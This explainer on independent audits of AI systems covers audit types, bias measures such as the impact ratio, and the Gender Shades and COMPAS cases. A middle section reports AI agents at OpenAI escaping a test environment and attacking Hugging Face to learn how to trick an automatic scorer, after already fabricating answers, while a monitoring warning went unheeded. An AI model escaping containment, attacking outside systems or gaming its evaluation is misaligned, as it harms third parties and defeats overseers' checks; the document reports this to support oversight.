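# Independent Audits of AI Systems for Bias and Risk

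## What is an independent audit of an AI system?

An independent audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditors neither built nor use the system, and they have no stake in the result. The practice comes from older fields. Accountants audit a company's books and inspectors check factories for safety so that investors and workers do not have to take the company's word. AI systems now sort job applications, assist with medical diagnoses and answer the public's questions, but the people they affect can rarely see how well or how fairly the systems work. Research on auditing them is fairly young. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*.

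Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that scores job applicants' résumés against the job description and ranks the applicants for the chain's recruiters. The software company that built the tool is its developer. The supermarket chain, which uses the tool on people, is its deployer. An independent auditor is not part of either company.

### How an audit differs from other checks

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of the field for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use words such as audit, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. As a result, a buyer or regulator may mistake one kind of check for another that would have supported a much stronger conclusion.

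An audit ends with a judgment of whether a system meets a set of criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines these criteria as conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, and that a system must meet in full to count as compliant with a law or standard. "The company has named a person who answers for bias risks" would qualify as a criterion, but "The tool shall be fair" would not, because two competent auditors could look at the same evidence and disagree. The paper's authors work at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, and modeled their framework on financial auditing.

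An *evaluation* is a test of what a system does or can do, such as running a batch of résumés through the ranking tool and recording the scores. An audit may include several evaluations, along with interviews and a review of documents, but an evaluation alone is not an audit. Bogen reports that METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models in partnership with the companies that make them, has said that people should not mistake this work for meaningful oversight.

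An *internal assessment* is a check that a developer or deployer carries out on its own system. Its advantage is that staff know the product and can examine it long before outsiders know that it exists. Its weakness is that the same company decides what to test, what to publish and whether to act. An impact assessment, which companies usually also carry out themselves, produces a reasoned list of possible harms rather than a pass or fail result.

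In the European Union, *conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The maker carries it out alone for some products, while a *notified body*, an outside organisation that an EU member state has authorised for the task, does so for others. Only assessment by a notified body is an independent audit. A *certificate* records only an outcome, so a reader needs the report behind it to know which criteria the auditor applied and to which version of the product.

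*Auditability* means that a system, its records and its data make an audit possible. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from transparency. A ranking tool whose workings are secret from the public can still be auditable if the developer has kept logs, test results and a record of the training data, and will show them to an auditor.

### Who examines, and at whose request

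*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three conventional kinds of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, one side of a contract examines the other side's product, or hires someone to do it, typically to check that the product meets the contract's terms. For example, a public authority might test software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the product, usually against existing standards.

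Sources disagree on whether an auditor paid by the developer is independent. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a proposal for an EU audit system, classes such auditors as second-party and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as independent if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. The stricter definition is clearer, but it would exclude ordinary financial audits, which the audited company pays for. From here on, "independent audit" and "third-party audit" include paid work under such safeguards.

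An outside audit can start in one of three ways. The first is that researchers, journalists or campaigners begin one uninvited. The Gender Shades study compared the error rates of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, across combinations of gender and skin tone. Its researchers credit the approach with getting three major providers to reduce the gaps substantially. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT and Claude, by imitating a hiring manager who asks for help with résumés. Nobody can veto such work or tone down its findings. But outsiders can usually test a product only once it is on the market, and without access to its inner workings. With the supermarket's tool, they could do little more than send in invented applications and see which ones get a reply. Raji and colleagues note that this kind of work is not conventionally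 considered auditing, although many researchers call it that.

A company may also commission an audit to manage its own risks or reassure customers. For example, HireVue and pymetrics both sell hiring software; HireVue hired the audit firm ORCAA, and pymetrics funded a team of academics. In such audits, the company gives the auditors access to documents, staff interviews and sometimes unreleased products, and has a say in what they examine.

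The third route is legal compulsion. New York City's Local Law 144, whose rules took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. A court case can also lead to a required audit. When Meta settled a US government claim over discriminatory housing advertisements, it had to hire an outside reviewer to check its advertising system against agreed measures.

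### Bias and risk

*Bias* here means a systematic difference between groups in how a system treats people or in how often it makes errors about them, so a single unfair rejection does not count. The groups are usually those that discrimination law protects, such as sex, race, age or disability. The ranking tool might put women near the top of the list less often than men, which is a gap in treatment. It might overlook well-qualified older applicants more often than well-qualified younger ones, which is a gap in errors. A tool can show one gap without the other, so an auditor has to say which one they mean. Either gap can arise without anyone intending it. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that hiring systems learn from past decisions that were biased.

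*Risk* is wider. Safety standards define it by the probability and the severity of harm to people, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain, and so it takes in events that have never happened. Discrimination is one such harm among many. For frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors cover four kinds of risk:

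- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with building weapons
- unintended behaviour, from the deletion of critical files to a system that resists human control
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence

Even the supermarket's tool carries some of this. A thief could steal the applicants' details, and applicants who understand the scoring could game it.

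Auditing for bias and auditing for risk often require different methods. To look for bias, an auditor can often count outcomes in existing records. A severe accident that has not yet occurred leaves no records, so the auditor has to reason from tests of what the system can do and from the state of the safeguards around it. Mökander and colleagues accordingly separate compliance audits, in which the auditor compares a system or company with set rules, from risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how things work and what could go wrong. Lam and colleagues would call the open-ended kind an assessment, because it need not end in a verdict. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice because an auditor who insists on fixed criteria may have little to audit against where no agreed standards exist.

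### An audit, step by step

The auditor first sets the scope, which includes deciding what counts as the tool. A hiring system may combine a parser that extracts facts from résumés, an algorithm that matches them to the job, a ranking model and a cut-off score, and these may come from different vendors. For the supermarket, the auditor interviews staff at the chain and at the developer, and records which version of the tool, which jobs and which months the audit covers. The auditor also decides whether to include the cut-off. If the chain chose it, the developer may not consider it its responsibility, even though applicants are eliminated at that step.

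Next the auditor chooses the criteria, or takes them from a law or standard. Lam and colleagues developed three groups of criteria for the New York law. The first covers the comparison of outcomes between demographic groups, for which the company must define the data, the demographic categories and what counts as a favourable outcome. The second requires somebody in the company to be responsible for bias risks and have enough influence to change the product. The third requires the company to have done a competent risk assessment itself. The law explicitly demands only the numerical comparison. Lam and colleagues added the other criteria because they doubt that the numbers are reliable when nobody in the company is in charge of them. Bogen adds that auditors should decide before the test what result would cause concern, since it is easy to explain away an awkward figure afterwards.

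The auditor then needs data and access to the model. The supermarket's auditor asks for past applications with their scores, rankings and outcomes, along with the applicants' sex and ethnicity where the chain has recorded them. The data often has gaps. A vendor may withhold some of it, citing trade secrets, and job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed hold data that an audit needs but, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi, have no duty to share it. Access to the model can range from sending inputs and reading outputs to inspecting its internals.

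The auditor must also decide who runs the tests. In a direct assessment the auditor runs them, while in an indirect verification the company runs them and the auditor checks the evidence, for instance by watching an employee repeat the calculation. Lam and colleagues favour verification because they argue that auditors who run the tests cannot easily judge their own rigour, though they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Verification suits a company with good records and honest staff, but an auditor who doubts either has reason to test directly.

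During testing, the auditor calculates the share of each group that reached the favourable outcome and compares the shares. The result depends heavily on what counts as "favourable". Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that shows candidates page by page, and recruiters are far more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor who counted everyone on the list as selected could find no difference between men and women, even if the first page held mostly men. The company's risk assessment may be the only document that mentions the pages, which is a good reason for the auditor who reads documents to talk to the one who does the statistics.

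Meanwhile, the auditor examines the organisation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) deals with in-house auditors, but it distinguishes between a control that is well designed and one that operates in practice, and external auditors need that distinction too. For example, the supermarket chain may have a sensible written rule that a recruiter looks again at a sample of low-scoring applicants. The auditor asks to see records of those reviews to check whether recruiters follow the rule.

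The audit report states whether the system met each criterion, gives the auditor's overall opinion and lists what was outside the scope. It should also give the level of assurance. "Reasonable" assurance means that the auditor had sufficient and appropriate evidence. "Limited" assurance is weaker because the auditor made fewer checks or had restricted access. The company may correct factual errors before publication, and a certificate may follow.

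Follow-up is the easiest step to skip, and Raji and colleagues warn that audited companies can ignore the results. If the auditor found too few women on the first page, the developer might change the scoring, and the auditor would then ask for evidence that the change worked. Findings also become outdated as developers retrain models and employers move cut-offs, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to include the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse once those conditions are no longer met.

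### The model, the deployed system and the organisation

The supermarket's tool may be built on a large language model, a general-purpose text system, from yet another company. An auditor could examine that model, the ranking tool as the chain runs it, or how one of the companies manages its AI. Mökander and colleagues recommend audits at all three levels, because a finding at one level does not carry over to the others.

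An AI system can be biased even when an audit finds no bias in one of its components. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé parser that shows no bias by itself but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. A result from one employer also may not hold for another with a different pool of applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports tests of general-purpose platforms and cautions against treating its findings as an assessment of the hiring systems that employers use.

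An audit of one system is not a safe basis for conclusions about the whole company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". A frontier developer has many models at once, including internal versions and variants for particular customers, and an auditor may have seen only the best behaved. The company's public product may be well protected while the files that contain the model are not, and a thief who took them could run the model without any of the product's safeguards. Conclusions about a company's procedures do not reliably extend to its products either, because auditors cannot foresee everything the products will do once they are in use.

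Brundage and colleagues conclude that it is best to audit the company as a whole. The argument is strong for frontier developers, because a dangerous model can do harm even if it is never sold. It is weaker for the job applicant, whose chances depend on how the ranking tool works with the supermarket's own settings and applicants. An auditor who wants to know whether the tool treats her fairly has to start by examining it as the supermarket uses it.

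## Why has independent auditing gained support?

The main argument for independent audits is that AI companies have a conflict of interest. A company that has built an AI system wants to sell it before its competitors sell theirs, but it also has to judge whether the system is safe and fair enough to release. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety staff can come under pressure to test less or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. The company's judgment can suffer even if nobody lies, because a bad result would delay the launch.

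Outsiders may also notice problems that a company's own staff miss. Members of close-knit teams tend to keep doubts to themselves, a pattern psychologists call groupthink, and an outsider has less reason to do so. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. An auditor who works with several companies can spot a weakness they share, or bring one company's good practice to another. A developer that expects an audit may deal with problems earlier.

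The public cannot check most of what a company says about its safeguards. Publishing a full description of the safeguards against requests for help with weapons would help people get around them, and few readers could interpret the technical records. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to read the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Audits could also benefit careful developers. If buyers cannot tell careful testing from careless testing, a careless company can make the same claims at lower cost.

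This is a strong argument against relying on internal assessments alone, but it gives weaker support to any particular audit. An auditor who wants the company's next contract, or who sees only what the company chooses to show, may miss the same problems.

### The comparison with other industries

Supporters add that other industries already have outside checks. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gives the example of a vacuum cleaner. Independent laboratories have tested its batteries and other parts for fire risk (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

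Voluntary certification can work for consumer products, because manufacturers will pay a testing organisation such as Underwriters Laboratories if customers avoid uncertified products. But a laboratory that tests a battery knows which failure to look for, and the batteries on sale are the same as the one it tested. A general-purpose AI model has too many uses for a tester to anticipate every failure, and its developer may change it weeks after the test. The person at risk is also not always the customer. The job applicants in the supermarket example did not choose the ranking tool and cannot switch to another.

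Aviation is the usual comparison for severe accidents. Regulators approve aircraft designs in advance, companies must report incidents, and some failings are crimes. Outside inspection is only one part of that system, so the industry's strong safety record is not evidence that audits alone would achieve as much. Aviation also illustrates the risk of self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues see the 737 MAX disasters as a case in which Boeing certified too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

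Financial auditing is the closest match to AI auditing in procedure. Accountants routinely examine companies' most sensitive records under confidentiality rules, which partly answers the objection that AI developers' secrets are too valuable to show anyone. But accountants check the records of a completed year against detailed accounting rules, and AI auditors often have neither advantage. Financial audits have also failed badly, as at Enron and Wirecard, and many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

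Several industries got rigorous checks only after people had died. Approval of medicines before sale became mandatory after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people, and aviation standards rose sharply after a crash at the Grand Canyon in 1956. Advocates of AI audits hope to have checks in place before a disaster happens. The older industries give them good reason to think outsiders can examine secret and complicated work, but evidence from AI is needed to determine whether audits improve AI products.

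### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best early evidence comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80% or more of the people had lighter skin, so a system could score well while often failing on darker faces. The researchers built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type, and the researchers counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

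Overall, the systems were right between 88% and 94% of the time. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The researchers found much the same pattern in the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They checked these separately because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference in error rates.

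Buolamwini and Gebru sent the *Gender Shades* results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then the original three had all released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The table gives the share of people each system labelled with the wrong sex.

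| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% | 0.0% |

IBM had meanwhile run its own version of the study and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate in the retest. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was more than 99% confident. There can be good reasons for such a threshold, but a buyer who saw only IBM's figure would have greatly underestimated how often the system made mistakes.

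The audit probably caused at least part of the improvement. The biggest gains were for the group the study had singled out, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The researchers had not released the photographs they used, so the companies could not simply train on them, although the paper gave enough detail for someone to assemble the same collection.

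The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had run the test on their products in 2017, so it is impossible to say whether they had improved more slowly than the others, or at all. Raji and Buolamwini had also picked Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first study, and Amazon because it was promoting its face recognition to police. Because the study covered only five companies and did not choose at random which ones to name, it cannot separate the effect of the audit from other differences between the companies. It also cannot separate the effect of the audit from that of the press coverage.

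A later test found that the improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that earlier audits had not covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities. In guessing sex, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's small gap, some months after *Actionable Auditing* had named the company, is further evidence that publicity works, though the two studies used different photographs. But Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, which suggests that they fixed only what auditors had measured.

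*Gender Shades* may also have been unusually effective. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, found that only some audit studies led to the accountability their authors wanted. *Gender Shades* had a simple and striking result, compared rival companies by name, and covered products that outsiders could test without permission. Few of the risks that people now worry about with frontier developers are as easy to measure from outside.

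### What widened support by 2026

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers and works on standards for those audits but does not conduct them. Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, told Kahn that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published at the same time, proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends that private auditors do most of the auditing under government supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology.

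AVERI's argument did not depend on new laws. Brundage expects that large customers, investors and insurers could each make an audit a condition of doing business with a developer. A publicly traded company might also face shareholder lawsuits if it had skipped audits and an accident then brought down its share price. Some of the people making this argument, or their employers, could gain business if they succeed. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would use audits to check compliance with its own standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems.

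Six months later, an accident at OpenAI closely fitted their argument. In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment at the company and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

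OpenAI's own monitoring and judgment had failed, and outsiders could hardly have caught the problem by testing its public products, because the model that led the attack was an internal prototype. The public also depended on the two companies for the facts. Three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

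OpenAI (2026) announced that an outside security firm, CrowdStrike, was helping to check its account of events, and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, were assessing the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Contrary to a common belief, the agents were not looking for the answers to their test, because they had already worked out how to fabricate them. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out both the June warning and the days in which the company failed to notice what had happened.

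A regular audit might not have prevented the breach. An auditor who tested the alarms could have found that they were inadequate, but staff would still have had to act on the warning in June. It is hard to say how many people the breach persuaded, because support was already growing. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) reviewed the proposals in the United States. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* describes a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates who want independent assessments. They do not all want the same thing, and CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists ideas including audits of particular uses of AI, private organisations that certify models, a government body that approves systems before release, and outsiders stationed inside AI companies.

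### Why companies might want audits

Some frontier developers already invite outside review. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, third parties have reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have assessed each other's systems. Brundage and colleagues consider these efforts a promising start but note that developers usually grant such access under private contracts and can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

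Companies have commercial reasons to support independent audits. An audit may find a fault before it causes an expensive accident, or reassure a hospital or government department that lacks the staff to test a model itself. Some insurers exclude harm from AI because they cannot estimate the risk, so audits may also make insurance easier to get. Companies have reason to want their competitors audited too, because one firm's failure can damage a whole industry. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread well beyond the companies responsible and lasted for years. Similarly, aviation industry leaders championed the 1926 US law that introduced some certification, because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

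Companies may also support auditing out of self-interest. A company that has harmed someone could present its audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues count this as a benefit because it reduces legal uncertainty for companies that adopt AI, but it could also cause the injured person to lose the case. A company that already pays for audits also gains if the law makes its competitors pay for them. That can be fair, since careful companies otherwise bear a cost that careless ones avoid, but the same fee is harder for a small competitor to afford than for a large one.

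Companies that help design the first audits may also get regulators and the public used to lenient ones. This could lead to audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sounder than it is. CDT warns that a badly designed system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

A company's motives are hard to establish, but the audit terms it accepts are easier to check. A developer that lets the auditor choose the scope and publish unwelcome findings gives up control that a company interested only in reassurance would keep. After the breach, OpenAI gave up some of that control. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but chose the dates itself.

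## How do auditors measure bias?

*Gender Shades* compared error rates, which was possible because the researchers knew the right answer for every photograph. An auditor of a hiring tool rarely knows the right answer, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Audits of hiring tools therefore usually begin with a simpler measure, the share of each group that the tool selects.

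### The impact ratio

The *impact ratio* is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the supermarket chain, and the ranking tool passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75. New York City's audit law uses this ratio.

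The usual test in the United States is the four-fifths guideline from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers and federal agencies have used for nearly 50 years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The supermarket's ratio of 0.75 would count as such evidence, though the chain could still defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. The regulations also allow a ratio above 0.8 to count if the difference between the groups is both statistically and practically significant.

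The guideline may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law on disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requested the opinion and had earlier explained to employers how this law might apply to AI selection tools (EEOC (2023)), now plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026 for the final action, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still be liable for disparate impact afterwards.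 Auditors could also keep calculating the ratio, but 0.8 would no longer be an official threshold.

The impact ratio can mislead readers of an audit report. If a tool passes 96% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But the tool rejects 20% of the women and 4% of the men, so a woman is five times as likely to be rejected. An auditor should print the selection rates next to the ratio.

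### Sample size

Now suppose only 40 women applied and the tool selected 6 of them. Their selection rate is still 15% and the ratio is still 0.75, but if the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 1.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It treats the applicants as a sample of all the people the tool might score, and gives the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the result. If the tool selects 6 of 40 women and 200 of 1,000 men, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.58. The tool might select women at about a third of the men's rate, or at more than one and a half times that rate. An auditor cannot conclude anything about bias from these figures, and should report that instead of a fail.

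With 1,000 women, the interval shrinks to between 0.62 and 0.91. The auditor can then be confident that the tool favours men, but much less confident about whether the true ratio is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool selected 20% of 100,000 men and 19.5% of 100,000 women, the difference would be statistically significant even though the ratio of the two rates is 0.975. A significance test cannot establish whether half a percentage point matters in practice. These problems are not specific to AI. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) gave reasons for caution about the rule well before employers had AI tools to rank applicants.

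Auditors often have data on only a small number of people in a group. A chain may have thousands of applicants but only a few dozen women over 50 from one ethnic minority, and fewer once the auditor excludes people who did not state their sex or ethnicity. The auditor can pool several years or several employers to get a larger sample, but the figures then mix different jobs and cut-offs, and a problem at one employer may not show up in the average.

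### Error rates

The impact ratio takes no account of whether the tool selected the right people. Where auditors can learn what happened later, they can compare the tool's predictions with the outcomes. Three measures do most of the work:

- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people flagged by the tool among those who did not have the predicted outcome.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people the tool failed to flag among those who did have the outcome.
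- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people who had the outcome among those the tool flagged.

"Positive" only means that the tool predicted the outcome would occur. If a court uses a tool to predict crime, a false positive harms the person wrongly flagged. If an employer uses one to predict good performance, applicants are harmed by false negatives, where the tool turns down capable people.

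The PPV is the proportion of people flagged by the tool who went on to do what it predicted. The two error rates are the proportions the tool misclassified among people who did it and among people who did not. This difference was central to the best-known dispute about algorithmic bias.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, the courts used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares errors for defendants with at least two years of follow-up. It counts a score of 5 or more, which the vendor labelled medium or high risk, as a prediction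 that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (FNR) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (PPV) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

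ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate. Both measures are valid, and the same data support both findings.

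In its reply to the company, ProPublica argued that the tool looks different to a judge than to a defendant. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, so the judge needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of high-scoring defendants who reoffend, to be similar across groups. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway.

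Some critics also thought that a cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but the gap in error rates was still large at 7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious problem. A mistake in assembling the data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the PPV, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding held up.

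Neither side could measure reoffending directly. ProPublica counted new arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates in the table partly reflect policing, and recalculating the error rates would not correct for that.

### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses brief algebra to show why Northpointe could not have satisfied both definitions by building a slightly better tool.

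Take a group of N people, of whom a share p, the base rate, will reoffend. The tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The PPV fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. With a PPV of 0.6, for instance, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

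FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,200 people, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 600 people reoffend and the tool flags 420 of them. At a PPV of 0.6, it must also flag 280 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, or 47%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 360 people reoffend and the tool flags 252 of them. It also wrongly flags 168 of the 840 people who do not reoffend, or 20%. The rate of wrong flags is higher in the first group because, at the same PPV, more correct flags mean more wrong ones, and fewer people in that group do not reoffend.

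A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but the groups would then differ on another measure. Holding the first group's false positive rate to 20% with the same PPV would mean missing 70% of its reoffenders, against 30% in the other group. A tool with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups would instead have a PPV of 78% in the first and 60% in the second. A judge who treated flags the same way for everyone would then be too harsh on the second group.

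Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that among people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, about 30% should turn out to have the outcome. The second is that the average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in every group. The third is the same requirement for people who do not have it.

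No scoring method can meet all three conditions except in two special cases. One is perfect prediction, where the tool predicts with certainty what each person will do. The other is equal base rates, where a tool can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that score would not help tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can approximately meet all three conditions only when one of the special cases approximately holds. The result does not depend on how the scores are computed, so it also applies to a panel of human experts.

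These proofs do not excuse every gap an auditor finds, though a developer might cite them that way. Auditors can use the relation to estimate how much of a gap the base rates account for. If COMPAS had performed equally well for both groups, at its overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37%, ProPublica's base rates would have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The observed rates were 45% and 23%. By this rough calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for 16 of the 21 percentage points. The other five come from the tool performing differently for the two groups, and an auditor could reasonably ask the company to explain them.

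### Choosing a measure

Mathematics can show that someone has to choose between definitions of fairness, but the choice depends on a judgment about which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no definition, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

An auditor choosing a measure of bias can start with how the tool is used. Chouldechova considers a policy in which everyone flagged as high risk gets a longer sentence, so a gap in false positive rates leads to a gap in punishment. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months for each flagged defendant, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The case for putting error rates first is strong in such a system. If a flag instead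 led to drug treatment or help with housing, a false positive would do the person little harm and might even benefit them, so the auditor should worry more about people the tool had missed.

Equal selection rates are easier to defend in hiring than in criminal justice. Chouldechova notes that law or regulation may call for similar proportions from each group in employment, but that it is hard to justify requiring a court's tool to flag equal shares of two groups with different reoffending rates. Even in hiring, though, recruiters and applicants want different things. The supermarket's recruiters want the women near the top of the list to be as good as the men there, while a capable woman who applied wants the same chance of getting there as a capable man. A tool could satisfy either the recruiters or the applicant and still have an impact ratio below 0.8.

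The auditor should choose both the measure and the threshold before the test, and the audit's criteria should explain the choice of measure. Bogen also wants auditors to disclose the assumptions behind their methods. If a law doesn't specify the measure, the auditor or the company paying for the audit chooses it, though neither has any special authority to do so. Reporting the other measures takes little extra work once the data has been collected, and it lets readers who would have chosen differently draw their own conclusions.

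### Paired testing

In paired testing, the tester makes two versions of the same job application that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compares the responses. Because the qualifications are identical, they cannot explain a systematic gap. The tester does not need records of real applicants' race or sex, or to know who would have done well in the job.

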